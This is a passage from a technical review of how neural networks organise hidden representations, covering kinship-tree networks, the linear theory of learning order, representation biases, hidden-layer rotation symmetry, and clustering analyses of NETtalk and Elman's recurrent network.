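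### Descent alone and the full set of relationships

Baek, Li and Tegmark, in *Investigating Representation Universality*, come closest to the comparison needed to test the redundancy explanation. In the 2024 version of the paper, they trained small networks on the family trees of the Kennedys, the Nehru-Gandhis and the Rothschilds. Some networks learned only whether one person is a descendant of another, which doesn't depend on sex. Others had to choose which of 18 relationships holds between two people, which is the reversed question again.

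With the full set of relationships, most of the codes they analysed had gender and generation as common features. Plots of the codes also showed groupings by couple and by siblings. They trained 200 networks for each combination of tree and task, and analysed only those that reached perfect accuracy on the training data:

| Family | Perfect runs out of 200, descent only | Perfect runs out of 200, full set |
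|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 123 | 52 |
| Nehru-Gandhi | 199 | 194 |
| Rothschild | 190 | 85 |

This is better evidence than one unit in one network, and gender appears where the explanation predicts it. The evidence would be stronger if Baek and colleagues had counted how many codes contained gender, instead of plotting examples, and had also looked for gender in the descent-only networks.

In a later version of the paper, Baek and colleagues used a tree of 15 people to examine the unusual code that the descent-only networks learned. Each person is a point on a plane. They found that a person's descendants all lie inside a cone that starts at that person's point, and everyone else lies outside it. The cone has the same shape and direction for everyone. This arrangement appeared for nine random seeds and two tree shapes.

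A cone is well suited to representing descent because adding two steps inside it gives another step inside it. If the steps from a grandmother to her daughter and from the daughter to her son both lie within the cone, the combined step from grandmother to grandson does too. The network therefore doesn't have to store separately that a descendant's descendants are also descendants.

The single numbers in such a code can be hard to interpret. For example, suppose the cone covers everything above and to the right of a person. A grandmother is at (0, 0), her two daughters are at (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the first daughter's son is at (2, 4). Both of his numbers are larger than his mother's and his grandmother's, but his first number is smaller than his aunt's, so the code correctly makes him a descendant of his mother and grandmother but not of his aunt. Splitting the family by the first number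 alone, between 1 and 2, puts the boy and his aunt on one side and his mother and grandmother on the other. No kinship term describes that split, although the two numbers together express descent perfectly.

### Kinship inside language models

Baek and colleagues looked for the same cone in five large language models. They gave each model a fictional family history followed by questions about it. They then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a chosen property from hidden activity, to find a part of the activity in which the people were arranged in the cone. When they replaced that activity with activity from a run on a different family, the model's answers changed accordingly. None of the other kinship experiments described so far made this kind of intervention, so there is stronger evidence that these models use the cone than that the other networks use any of their labelled units.

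Baek and colleagues are still cautious, noting in the 2025 abstract that nobody knows the correct internal representation of a graph such as a family tree, so there is nothing to check a proposed one against. They also tested whether different models use compatible codes by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another through a small trained adapter. Only some pairs worked well together.

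In the 2024 version, Baek and colleagues report that language models' codes for family members often varied most along a gender direction, and that the next directions carried some information about generation. This is the reverse of the 1986 result, in which generation had its own person unit and sex had none.

Inputs and training can explain the difference. First names usually indicate sex, so a language model's inputs aren't neutral like those of the 1986 network. The model is also trained to predict "he" and "she" in all kinds of text, and gender helps with that even without kinship questions. The finding fits the idea that networks encode what helps with their task, but it can't show that kinship questions produced the gender direction.

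It is also unclear what such a direction represents. *GKnow* (2026) distinguishes factual gender (the link between "woman" and "she") from stereotypical gender (the link between "nurse" and "she"). It examines how far the two are entangled in language models, partly by switching off individual neurons. A direction that separates the Kennedy men from the Kennedy women could reflect both. For example, a senator might be further towards the male end than his brother because of his job.

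Other recent work is about how language models reason through family relationships. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively* (2026) uses 900 short stories in which finding a relationship takes two to ten steps. It reads the model's provisional answer at each layer, and it also tracks how replacing relationships in the stories affects each layer. These methods can help show at which layer a model arrives at "aunt", but not whether it stores the aunt's generation and branch as separate features. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) finds that models' kinship reasoning depends on how a problem presents the family. A cone found with one style of family history may therefore not appear with another.

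### Would people group relatives by sex?

The missing sex unit is surprising because we expect people to group relatives by sex. Languages differ in how far they do this. Le, Lindeman and Alhama, in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, collected the words for 32 kinds of relative in English, Dutch, Spanish and Northern Vietnamese. English and Vietnamese divide up a parent's siblings quite differently:

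| Relative | English | Northern Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's younger sister | aunt | *dì* |
| Father's younger sister | aunt | *cô* |
| Mother's younger brother | uncle | *cậu* |
| Father's younger brother | uncle | *chú* |
| Either parent's elder sister | aunt | *bác* or *bác gái* |
| Either parent's elder brother | uncle | *bác* or *bác trai* |

English distinguishes these relatives only by sex. Vietnamese also uses side of the family and relative age, and its word *bác* can refer to either sex. *Con* likewise means a son or a daughter. In the Vietnamese text that Le and colleagues searched, *con* was about twice as common as the two longer forms that specify sex. So a network that groups relatives without regard to sex may be doing something that people also do.

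Le and colleagues also trained pairs of neural networks to develop their own kin terms. One network, the speaker, received a family tree and a target relative, and sent one word from a vocabulary of 128 initially meaningless words. The other, the listener, had to pick the target from six candidates. The researchers repeated this joint training 50 times.

They then measured two properties of each naming system. Its complexity, *C*, is the amount of information the words carry about which relative the speaker means. It is zero if one word covers everyone and highest if every relative has a separate word. The information loss, *L*, measures how poorly the listener can identify the relative from the word. Le and colleagues prove that *L* can never be less than *H* − *C*, where *H* is the uncertainty about the relative before the speaker says anything. They stopped training when the networks were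 about as accurate as human naming. The invented systems were then closer to this limit than human systems were when paired with a simulated listener whose choices changed at random 1% of the time.

The measure can't show that the networks came up with human-like kin terms, because any set of groups reaches the limit exactly if the listener interprets the words in the best possible way. A language with a single word for "grandmother or younger brother" would pass as easily as English does. Le and colleagues compare how efficient the systems are, not which relatives they group together. The experiment also couldn't show that networks find gender without being given it, because each relative's gender and relative age were part of the input.

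Some human kin categories also depend on facts that aren't in a family tree. McKellin (1995), in *Cognition, Meaning and Kinship*, studied the Managalase of Papua New Guinea, whose word *vue* can cover same-sex siblings, certain cousins, people whose ancestors gardened on the same land, and people who help each other with feasts. He represented these ties in a network, setting its connections from interviews rather than by backpropagation. When he queried it about the Bun'ora clan, the men it linked most strongly to the clan were three brothers who more often identified themselves in public with another clan, Misaj. The brothers shared many other ties with Bun'ora members, including land. A network trained only on who is whose parent or spouse could not learn a category like this, because its data would include no information about gardens or feasts.

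## Why gradient descent favours some partitions over others

The kinship networks encoded distinctions that were useful for their task. But a task usually offers more useful distinctions than a network needs, and usefulness alone doesn't determine which ones the network learns first, how strongly the hidden layer encodes them, or whether any of them has its own unit. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exact answers for a simplified kind of network.

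### A network simple enough to solve

The network has one hidden layer and no squashing function, so each unit's activity is the weighted sum of the activities that feed into it. If W¹ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W² the weights out of it, the output for an input *x* is *ŷ* = W²W¹*x*. Researchers call this a deep linear network. It can't compute anything that a network without a hidden layer couldn't, because W²W¹ is a single matrix. Its training is still worth studying because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in the other, as it does in the networks people use in practice. Backpropagation trains the network in small steps that reduce the error, a method called gradient descent.

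Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as examples. Each has a one-hot input, and the network has to produce its properties. The arithmetic works out neatly with these seven:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
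| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The theory starts from the input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each property goes with each item. If training presents each item once per sweep, that matrix is this table multiplied by a constant.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the matrix into modes. Each mode has a vector **v** that places the items along a line, a vector **u** that gives the properties that vary along it, and a singular value *s*, which is the mode's strength. Adding up *s***uv**ᵀ over all the modes gives back the original table. Here there are four:

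| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 58% |
| Animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 25% |
| Canary or salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8% |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 8% |

A mode's share is its part of the sum of squared entries. The difference between the canary and the salmon is weak because it only concerns flying and swimming. The difference between animals and plants accounts for movement and roots, and gives some information about the other properties, since only the animals fly or swim and only the plants have bark or petals.

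If training starts from small random weights, the network's own input-output matrix has the same modes as the data, and only their strengths change. Let *a* be a mode's current strength in the network, which has to rise from nearly 0 to *s*. This strength is the product of a part in W¹ and a part in W². The two parts grow together, so each is about √*a*, and each grows in proportion to the other part and to the remaining error, *s* − *a*. The product therefore grows at the rate 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/τ, where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Solving this equation gives the learning curve of each mode:

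*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

Here *a*₀ is the initial strength. The curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow at first, even though the error is large, because *a* is tiny. Growth then speeds up, and *a* levels off at *s*. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/*s*, so the network learns strong modes before weak ones.

In the example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting strength of 0.001, the network has half-learned what the items have in common after 149 sweeps, the difference between animals and plants after 215, and the two finer distinctions after 345. This order comes from having two layers of weights to adjust. A network with no hidden layer would half-learn all four at the same time, after about 69 sweeps.

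Learning in this order also produces temporary mistakes. Once the network has learned that the salmon is an animal, but not yet how it differs from the canary, it partly treats the salmon as something that flies. In the example, no training case pairs salmon with flying, yet the output for "salmon can fly" climbs to about 0.38 after some 260 sweeps, then falls back to 0 as the network learns the weaker mode.

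The last two modes in the table have the same strength, so another set of distinctions can replace them and describe the data equally well. For example, adding the two modes together and rescaling gives an equally strong mode with the canary and the oak at one end and the salmon and the rose at the other. People wouldn't normally sort the four that way. Exact ties must be rare in real data, but near ties are probably common among fine distinctions, and small chance variations in the data then determine which mixture appears.

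### Which categories are strong enough

Saxe and colleagues also worked out when a category is too weak for the network to find at all. Suppose the data contain *N*ₒ items and *N*f properties, and that *K*ₒ of the items form a category because they tend to share *K*f of the properties. Each of these properties turns up with probability *p* in the category's members and *q* elsewhere. The coherence of the category is

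*C* = (*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*)) × *K*ₒ*K*f / √(*N*ₒ*N*f)

and the network learns the category only if *C* is above 1. For example, take 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1. A category of 40 items with 40 shared properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can find it. One with 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71 and disappears in the noise.

This helps to explain why hidden layers often find partitions that have names. People have a word for dogs but not for red things that can't swim, and dogs share far more properties with one another. If people name coherent categories and networks learn coherent categories, the two will often agree even when the network has no information about which words exist. They will disagree when a category is coherent in the training data but not in people's experience, or the other way round. If two items have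 identical properties, the distinction between them has zero strength and the network never learns it, much as Hinton's person units left out sex.

The strong modes form a tree in the animal and plant example, but they don't have to. Saxe and colleagues note that "male" and "female" link items from distant branches, which can produce a mode that cuts across the hierarchy. When items form a ring, as the months of the year might, each shares most with its neighbours and the modes are waves around the ring. The two longest waves have equal strength and can combine in any proportion, so a contrast between January and July has no advantage over one between February and August.

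### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Exclusive-or shows the limits of the theory. Its output is on half the time whether the first input is on or off, and the same is true for the second input. Neither input correlates with the output, so a linear network learns only the average output. A network with squashing functions can solve the task, but the correlation matrix does not predict which hidden units it will use.

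The order of learning carries over better to nonlinear networks. Saxe and colleagues compare their equations for linear networks with an earlier nonlinear network that learned about animals and plants. Its hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items, as the linear theory predicts for data with this structure.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares two optimizers, which are rules for turning gradients into weight changes. One is ordinary gradient descent, and the other is Muon, a fast optimizer that some developers now use for language models. Muon is designed to make all the modes of each weight change the same size. In a linear network, a simplified version of Muon learns every mode at the same speed, so the weakest modes finish first because they need to grow the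 least. In the four-item example, the network would finish learning the difference between the canary and the salmon before the difference between animals and plants.

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained nonlinear image networks on handwritten digits, adding to each image one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. Either the digit's shape or the pixel was enough to classify the training images, so they tested the networks on images in which the two disagreed. The network trained with gradient descent relied on the digit's shape for much longer, while the one trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. But this advantage depended on the data. When they made the pixel bright enough to be the stronger feature, gradient descent did worse than Muon on digits without a pixel.

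Their clearest result about hidden codes comes from a linear network with seven possible input sources and seven possible output sources. Each input source had its own code for the same four numbers, and the network had to turn each number into a particular output. Training covered 14 of the 49 pairings of sources. With gradient descent, the network also gave the right outputs for the 35 unseen pairings, so it had found one shared code for the four numbers. With simplified Muon, it learned the 14 pairings equally well but did badly on the rest. Whether networks learn broad distinctions first therefore depends on the training method as well as the network, and the claim that they do may not hold for models trained with newer optimizers.

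The amount of training data also affects which partition a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to find the shortest description of the data, counting both the rule and the corrections it needs. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to state and needs half a bit of correction per example, while a better but more complex rule takes 1,000 bits and needs a tenth of a bit per example. The shortcut gives the shorter description up to 2,250 examples, and the complex rule does after that. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor. A network may therefore sort its inputs by a crude cue only because it has seen too few examples for a better cue to shorten the total description.

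Researchers also measure simplicity in ways that aren't equivalent, as *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out. Some, for instance, count a function as simple if its output varies slowly with the input, while others look at how sensitive it is to small changes. In the linear theory, the measure is the strength of a mode, but a distinction that is strong in this sense may be hard to compute from realistic inputs.

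### Simple and early features take up more room

Two features can matter equally to a network's output but account for very different shares of the hidden layer's activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training networks to output two unrelated features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly, even for strings they had not seen.

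*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in activity in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. Most individual units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually responded more to the easy one. Someone who labelled each unit by whatever best explained its activity would therefore conclude that the layer represented little besides a single digit.

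Part of the difference comes from the order in which networks learn the features. Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so it has a head start. When they trained networks on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

The rest of the gap comes largely from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. Exclusive-or, for example, can be computed through two different pairs of intermediate steps, and these steps also take up activity. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much activity depended on the four relevant digits in any way. With this broader measure, and with the hard feature trained first, the gap disappeared and sometimes slightly reversed. The earlier measure had left out much of the layer's work on the hard feature because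 that work did not take the form of a unit or direction representing the answer.

A feature's frequency also had an effect. In another experiment, features present in 10% of the training examples explained less of the networks' activity than equally difficult features present in 50%, although the networks output both correctly.

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether the extra activity meant that the easy feature was more important to the network. They found the average difference in hidden activity between inputs with and without a feature, and added or subtracted multiples of it. Changes along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's output for that feature and left the other output alone. Changes along the hard feature's direction reversed only the hard feature's output, and they could be much smaller. The network was therefore using the weakly represented feature, and its output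 depended on quite small differences in activity.

The bias towards easy features has exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in images. One common design favoured colour, the easiest feature, as expected. But the ResNet, a design with connections that skip layers, favoured shape, even though it learned shape most slowly. When each image contained three objects and the task required simpler answers, the ResNet favoured colour and texture instead. One combination of optimizer and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) also produced a slight preference for hard features. So the amount of activity devoted to a feature is a poor guide to its importance, and no simple rule corrects for this.

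This bias also makes comparisons between networks misleading. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on the same set of hard features could look less similar to one another than to networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. They acknowledge that the word "bias" is debatable, because easy and hard features require different computations. But a researcher who assumes the largest differences in activity are the most important will be misled either way.

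### Rotating the hidden layer

Even in a linear network with an exactly known set of modes, the task leaves the hidden units largely undetermined. Choose any invertible matrix **Q**, meaning one whose effect another matrix, **Q**⁻¹, can undo. Replace W¹ with **Q**W¹ and W² with W²**Q**⁻¹. The output is now

W²**Q**⁻¹**Q**W¹*x* = W²W¹*x*

which is the same as before for every input. But the hidden activity has changed from *h* to **Q***h*. Since **Q** can stretch and skew the hidden layer as well as rotate it, it can move the canary closer to the oak than to the salmon without affecting a single answer. So the task determines neither what each unit responds to nor which items lie close together.

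Weight decay removes much of this freedom. Suppose **Q** doubles the activity of one hidden unit, so that its incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve. If the squared incoming weights and the squared outgoing weights each added up to 1 before, their total rises from 2 to 4.25. Weight decay in effect penalises the sum of squared weights, so it discourages this change. Rotating or reflecting the hidden layer leaves the sum unchanged. When the weights are as small as the task allows, these are the only changes that weight decay does not penalise. Starting from small random weights leads to nearly the same result, even without weight decay.

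(Weight decay also discourages fine distinctions. It lowers the final strength of every mode by the same amount, and removes any mode that was weaker than that amount to begin with. In the four-item example, enough decay to subtract 1.2 would leave the network able to tell animals from plants but not a canary from a salmon.)

Rotation can change the apparent meaning of a unit completely. Suppose one hidden unit in the example codes animal or plant and another codes canary or salmon. The table shows their activities in the smallest-weight solution, before and after a rotation of these two units by 45 degrees:

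| Unit | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: animal or plant | 0.66 | 0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 |
| Before: canary or salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| After: first unit | 0.97 | −0.03 | −0.47 | −0.47 |
| After: second unit | 0.03 | −0.97 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Someone inspecting the rotated network would probably call the first unit a canary detector, and might call the second a plant unit with an oddly low activation for salmon. No single unit separates animals from plants any more, but the layer as a whole separates them exactly as well as before. The distances between items are also unchanged. In every smallest-weight solution, the canary's full hidden pattern is 1.41 from the salmon's and 1.65 from the oak's.

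Saxe and colleagues confirmed this by simulation. Two networks that started from different small random weights ended up with quite different units but nearly identical similarities between items. Networks that started from large random weights differed in both. The task can therefore determine the similarities between items even when the random starting weights determine what each unit means, but the similarities are reliable only if something has kept the weights small.

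Nonlinear units narrow the freedom further. Many modern networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive total unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. Because each unit does this separately, rotating the layer generally changes the output. As Braun and colleagues explain, one can still reorder the units without changing the output, or multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Weight decay removes the second option, leaving only reordering. This gives single units a special status that they don't have in a linear network.

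Hidden units still need not mean the same thing in every run. Ruling out rotations of one solution does not rule out entirely separate solutions, such as the two pairs of hidden units that solve exclusive-or. A squashing function also does not guarantee that each feature gets its own unit, since cybertronai's family-tree network had one and still spread nationality over three units. The network's directions fit the linear theory better than its units do, because the two strongest directions, nationality and generation, both greatly affect the answers.

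### How far the hidden code can vary

If small weights tie the hidden code to the task, why should a network have small weights? Braun and colleagues looked for practical advantages. They proved that in a linear network with one hidden layer, neither doing well on new data nor coping with noisy inputs requires a code that reflects the task. Both depend only on the overall function the network computes, and an elephant-shaped code can implement the best function as well as any other.

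When the noise is in the *weights* instead, an error in an incoming weight reaches the output multiplied by the outgoing weights, and an error in an outgoing weight reaches it multiplied by the hidden activity. The network is therefore most robust when both the outgoing weights and the hidden activity are small, and then the training data completely determine the similarities between items. Brains and networks that must work with unreliable connections might therefore develop similar codes.

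Braun and colleagues tested nonlinear networks too. They trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 of the images, laid out as a grid, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before. They also altered eight trained networks in ways that exactly preserved their functions, for example by adding hidden units that had no effect on the output. Most of these changes made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights, as the linear theory would suggest.

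The main limitation is that they built the strange codes deliberately. Their proofs cover every solution, including many that ordinary training would never reach, and leave open how training selects among them. The elephants show that correct answers don't guarantee a sensible code, but not that networks in practice have senseless ones.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) comes closer to ordinary training. It trained recurrent networks, the kind Allen used, on standard neuroscience tasks one after another, and penalised each one for activity that could be predicted from that of earlier networks. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they stored information in continually changing patterns of activity instead of the usual stable ones. Some of them did better than the usual solutions in difficult conditions outside the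 training data. So gradient descent can reach unusual codes when something pushes it away from the usual ones.

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that recurrent networks with identical settings could find qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the causes of this variation on a larger scale in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. They use "solution degeneracy" to mean how much networks trained on the same task differ.

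Researchers trained 3,400 recurrent networks, with 50 random starts for each condition, on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves of a given frequency, and keeping track of a position from speed and direction. For each task, they stopped training every network at the same level of error. They then compared the networks' weights (allowing for reordered units), how their hidden activity changed over time, and their errors on sequences or delays twice as long as those in training.

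| Change | Hidden activity over time | Weights | Errors on longer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| More feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complex weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning here means how much training changes the hidden activity, rather than using what the random starting weights already provide. It is probably one reason harder tasks have opposite effects on activity and weights. A harder task can be solved in fewer ways, but the weights have to move further from their different starting points to reach a solution.

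In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a summary of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks or penalties on the weights to researchers looking for mechanisms that networks share. The same advice would be reasonable for finding repeatable hidden partitions, but the evidence is indirect because the activity measure in the table compares how patterns change over time, not how they group the inputs. When Huang and colleagues compared the hidden patterns themselves, the four factors did not constrain them in the same way.

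Parts of a solution may also recur across training runs more reliably than the whole. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learned to switch between fast and slow rhythms. Their internal structure varied from run to run, but in most runs the group of units behind one slow rhythm was relatively independent of the others. A researcher who examined only one network could not have told which parts would recur.

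### The fractured representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues argue that gradient descent on a fixed goal tends to produce hidden codes that are bad as well as varied, which they describe as fractured and entangled. A code is fractured if the network handles one idea with several unconnected mechanisms, as if it had separate procedures for counting bricks and counting apples. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, so that changing a person's hair colour in an image also changes the trees behind them. The opposite is a unified factored representation, with one mechanism per idea and no interference between them.

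Their main evidence comes from the two networks that draw the same skull. The better-organised one came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from 15 at a time. The software then made random changes to the networks behind the chosen pictures. The other network had the same layered structure but started from random weights and was trained by gradient descent.

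In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides don't match until the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network sometimes opens the mouth or makes the skull wink, but in the trained copy it nearly always distorts the skull in a meaningless way. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results, and so did networks with rectified linear units.

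Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that the trained copy has a good code that doesn't line up with its units, as the rotation argument suggests it might. They looked at the directions in which the hidden activity varied most, and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained copy looked disordered in both tests, while the Picbreeder skull kept varying in meaningful ways. They admit that they chose the printed examples of weight changes to show both networks at their best, but they have published the complete set.

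The cause of the difference is harder to identify. The Picbreeder network grew from a small one, and its ancestors were symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull, so later features could build on the symmetry. The copy was trained directly on the finished picture. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary method, given a fixed target picture and no human users, produced larger and apparently messier networks. This suggests that the difference came from the steps leading to the picture rather than from the method of changing the weights.

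People also chose which pictures survived at every step. Networks in which small changes had sensible effects would have produced more attractive offspring, so human taste may have indirectly selected hidden units that people can understand. If so, the skull shows that a network can have units that match human concepts when humans guide its development, but it is less useful as a standard for what training alone should find.

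Reproducing a single picture is also an unusual task, because the network was given the colour of every point in training and never had to use symmetry to fill in something missing. If it had to draw thousands of skulls, a shared mechanism for symmetry might make the task much easier. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is weaker. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three out of three trials, but answered 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They take this as clear evidence of separate adding mechanisms, but the model might have had one mechanism and fed it the wrong numbers when the question was about animals. GPT-4 answered both correctly, though they point out that a fractured network can also give perfect answers. By the same reasoning, wrong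 answers can't show that a network is fractured unless someone examines its internal workings.

*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries to produce better-organised codes by rewarding a network for hidden activity that compresses well. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct that activity. The idea is that a code with one mechanism per concept should take less space to describe than one full of near-duplicates. The paper tests the method on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to get new ones right. With the best version of the method, networks typically began to generalise sooner than with weight decay alone. This suggests that compressible codes are useful for generalising, but a code can be compact without dividing things the way a person would, as the mixed mode that pairs the canary with the oak illustrates.

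## Grouping the activity of hidden layers

Rotating a hidden layer changes what each unit responds to but leaves the distances between items the same. A method that uses only those distances could therefore find the same groups in two networks whose units respond to different things. Hierarchical clustering is such a method. Researchers began to use it in the late 1980s on networks that had become too large to read weight by weight, the way Hinton had read his.

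### Building the tree

The procedure has four steps:

1. The analyst gives the network each item and records the activity of every hidden unit. If there are 80 hidden units, each item yields a list of 80 numbers. When an item occurs in many contexts, the analyst usually averages its lists.
2. A program computes the distance between every pair of items. This is usually the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
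3. The program merges the two nearest items into a group.
4. It then merges the next nearest pair, which may include groups it has already formed, and continues until everything is in one group.

The result is a tree in which similar items join near the tips and dissimilar ones near the root. In the smallest-weight network for the canary, salmon, oak and rose, the two animals are 1.41 apart, as are the two plants, and each animal is 1.65 from each plant. The program therefore joins canary to salmon and oak to rose, then joins the two pairs.

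The analyst also has to choose how to measure the distance between two groups, and this choice can change the tree. Single linkage uses the distance between their nearest members, and complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest. If four items lie on a line at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, single linkage joins the first two and then adds the others one at a time, while complete linkage first makes two pairs. The program also draws a tree for any data, including random points, so a tree alone is not evidence that the data contain real groups.

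### NETtalk

In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a network called NETtalk to turn spelling into speech sounds. It receives seven letters at a time and must output the sound of the middle one. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries. These 203 input units feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Twenty-one of the output units mostly stand for phonetic features, such as the height of the tongue, and the other five mark stress and syllable boundaries.

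The network Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed got 95% of the sounds right on 1,000 common words. About a fifth of its hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in several regularities and had no simple label. They therefore averaged the hidden activity for each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as the letter "c" pronounced as "k", and clustered the averages using complete linkage.

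The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. It grouped consonants more by sound than by spelling, but it grouped vowels by letter, even though the training targets included tongue position for every vowel. A phonetician would arrange vowels by tongue position, which puts the "a" of "bake" closer to the "e" of "bet" than to the "a" of "father".

Two more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same hierarchies apart from some details, although their final weights were completely different. Sejnowski and Rosenberg couldn't find units in different networks that did the same job. This is good evidence that the groups are more repeatable than the units, as the theory of linear networks suggests.

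But repeating the training doesn't show that the groups came from learning, because all three networks were trained on the same words. Two correspondences that share a letter also share an active input unit, which would make their hidden patterns somewhat alike even in an untrained network. The input also includes the neighbouring letters, which tend to differ between vowels and consonants. The grouping of consonants by sound is harder to explain this way, since the one-hot letters contain no information about sound.

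### The same task with different targets

In *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, Rosenberg (1987) replaced the phonetic features in the targets with a separate output unit for each sound. He trained this version on about 16,000 words, then averaged its hidden activity for each of 48 sounds in 1,000 new words.

Vowels and consonants separated again, with two exceptions, but the finer groups were roughly the reverse of the earlier ones. Vowels now grouped first by whether the tongue is towards the front or the back of the mouth, and then by its height. Consonants now grouped by letter. For example, the opening sounds of "thin", "this", "chin", "shin" and "test" were grouped together because the spellings of these sounds often include "t".

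It looks as if the network had worked out the phonetics of vowels from spelling alone. Rosenberg checked the dictionary and found that much of the phonetic arrangement was already there. These are the percentages of the time that each letter spells four of the vowels:

| Vowel | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beat" (front) | 0.0 | 35.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 39.1 |
| "bit" (front) | 2.1 | 17.9 | 76.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
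| "boot" (back) | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 45.7 | 50.5 | 0.0 |
| "book" (back) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Vowels pronounced in nearby parts of the mouth tend to be spelled with the same letters. When Rosenberg used spelling to predict whether each of ten vowels was at the front or back, the correlation with the true values was 0.95, and with hidden activity it was 0.96. For tongue height the correlations were 0.79 and 0.96, so the hidden layer may have added information about height by combining several letters. However, each prediction had three or four adjustable weights for only ten vowels, which makes high correlations easy to get.

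Spelling may explain the vowel groups in both versions of NETtalk. In the first analysis, each item was a letter paired with a sound, so vowels with the same letter were grouped together. In the second, each item was a sound averaged over all its spellings, so vowels that shared letters were grouped together, and those happen to be phonetically similar. The analyst's choice of what to average could account for much of the apparent disagreement.

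### Word classes from word order

*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) trained a simple recurrent network, the design Allen later used for kinship, to predict the next word in a stream of short sentences. The network had 150 hidden units, and its input was a one-hot code for each of 29 words. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from templates such as "human noun, eating verb, food noun" and joined them without breaks. Training made six passes through the stream.

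Nobody can predict the next word with certainty, but the network's outputs came close to the actual probabilities of the possible next words. Elman then averaged the hidden activity for each word over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages:

- Verbs separated from nouns, then divided by whether they need an object, can take one or never take one.
- Nouns divided into animate and inanimate.
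- Animate nouns divided into humans and animals, and the animals into large and small.
- Inanimate nouns included groups of breakable things and food.

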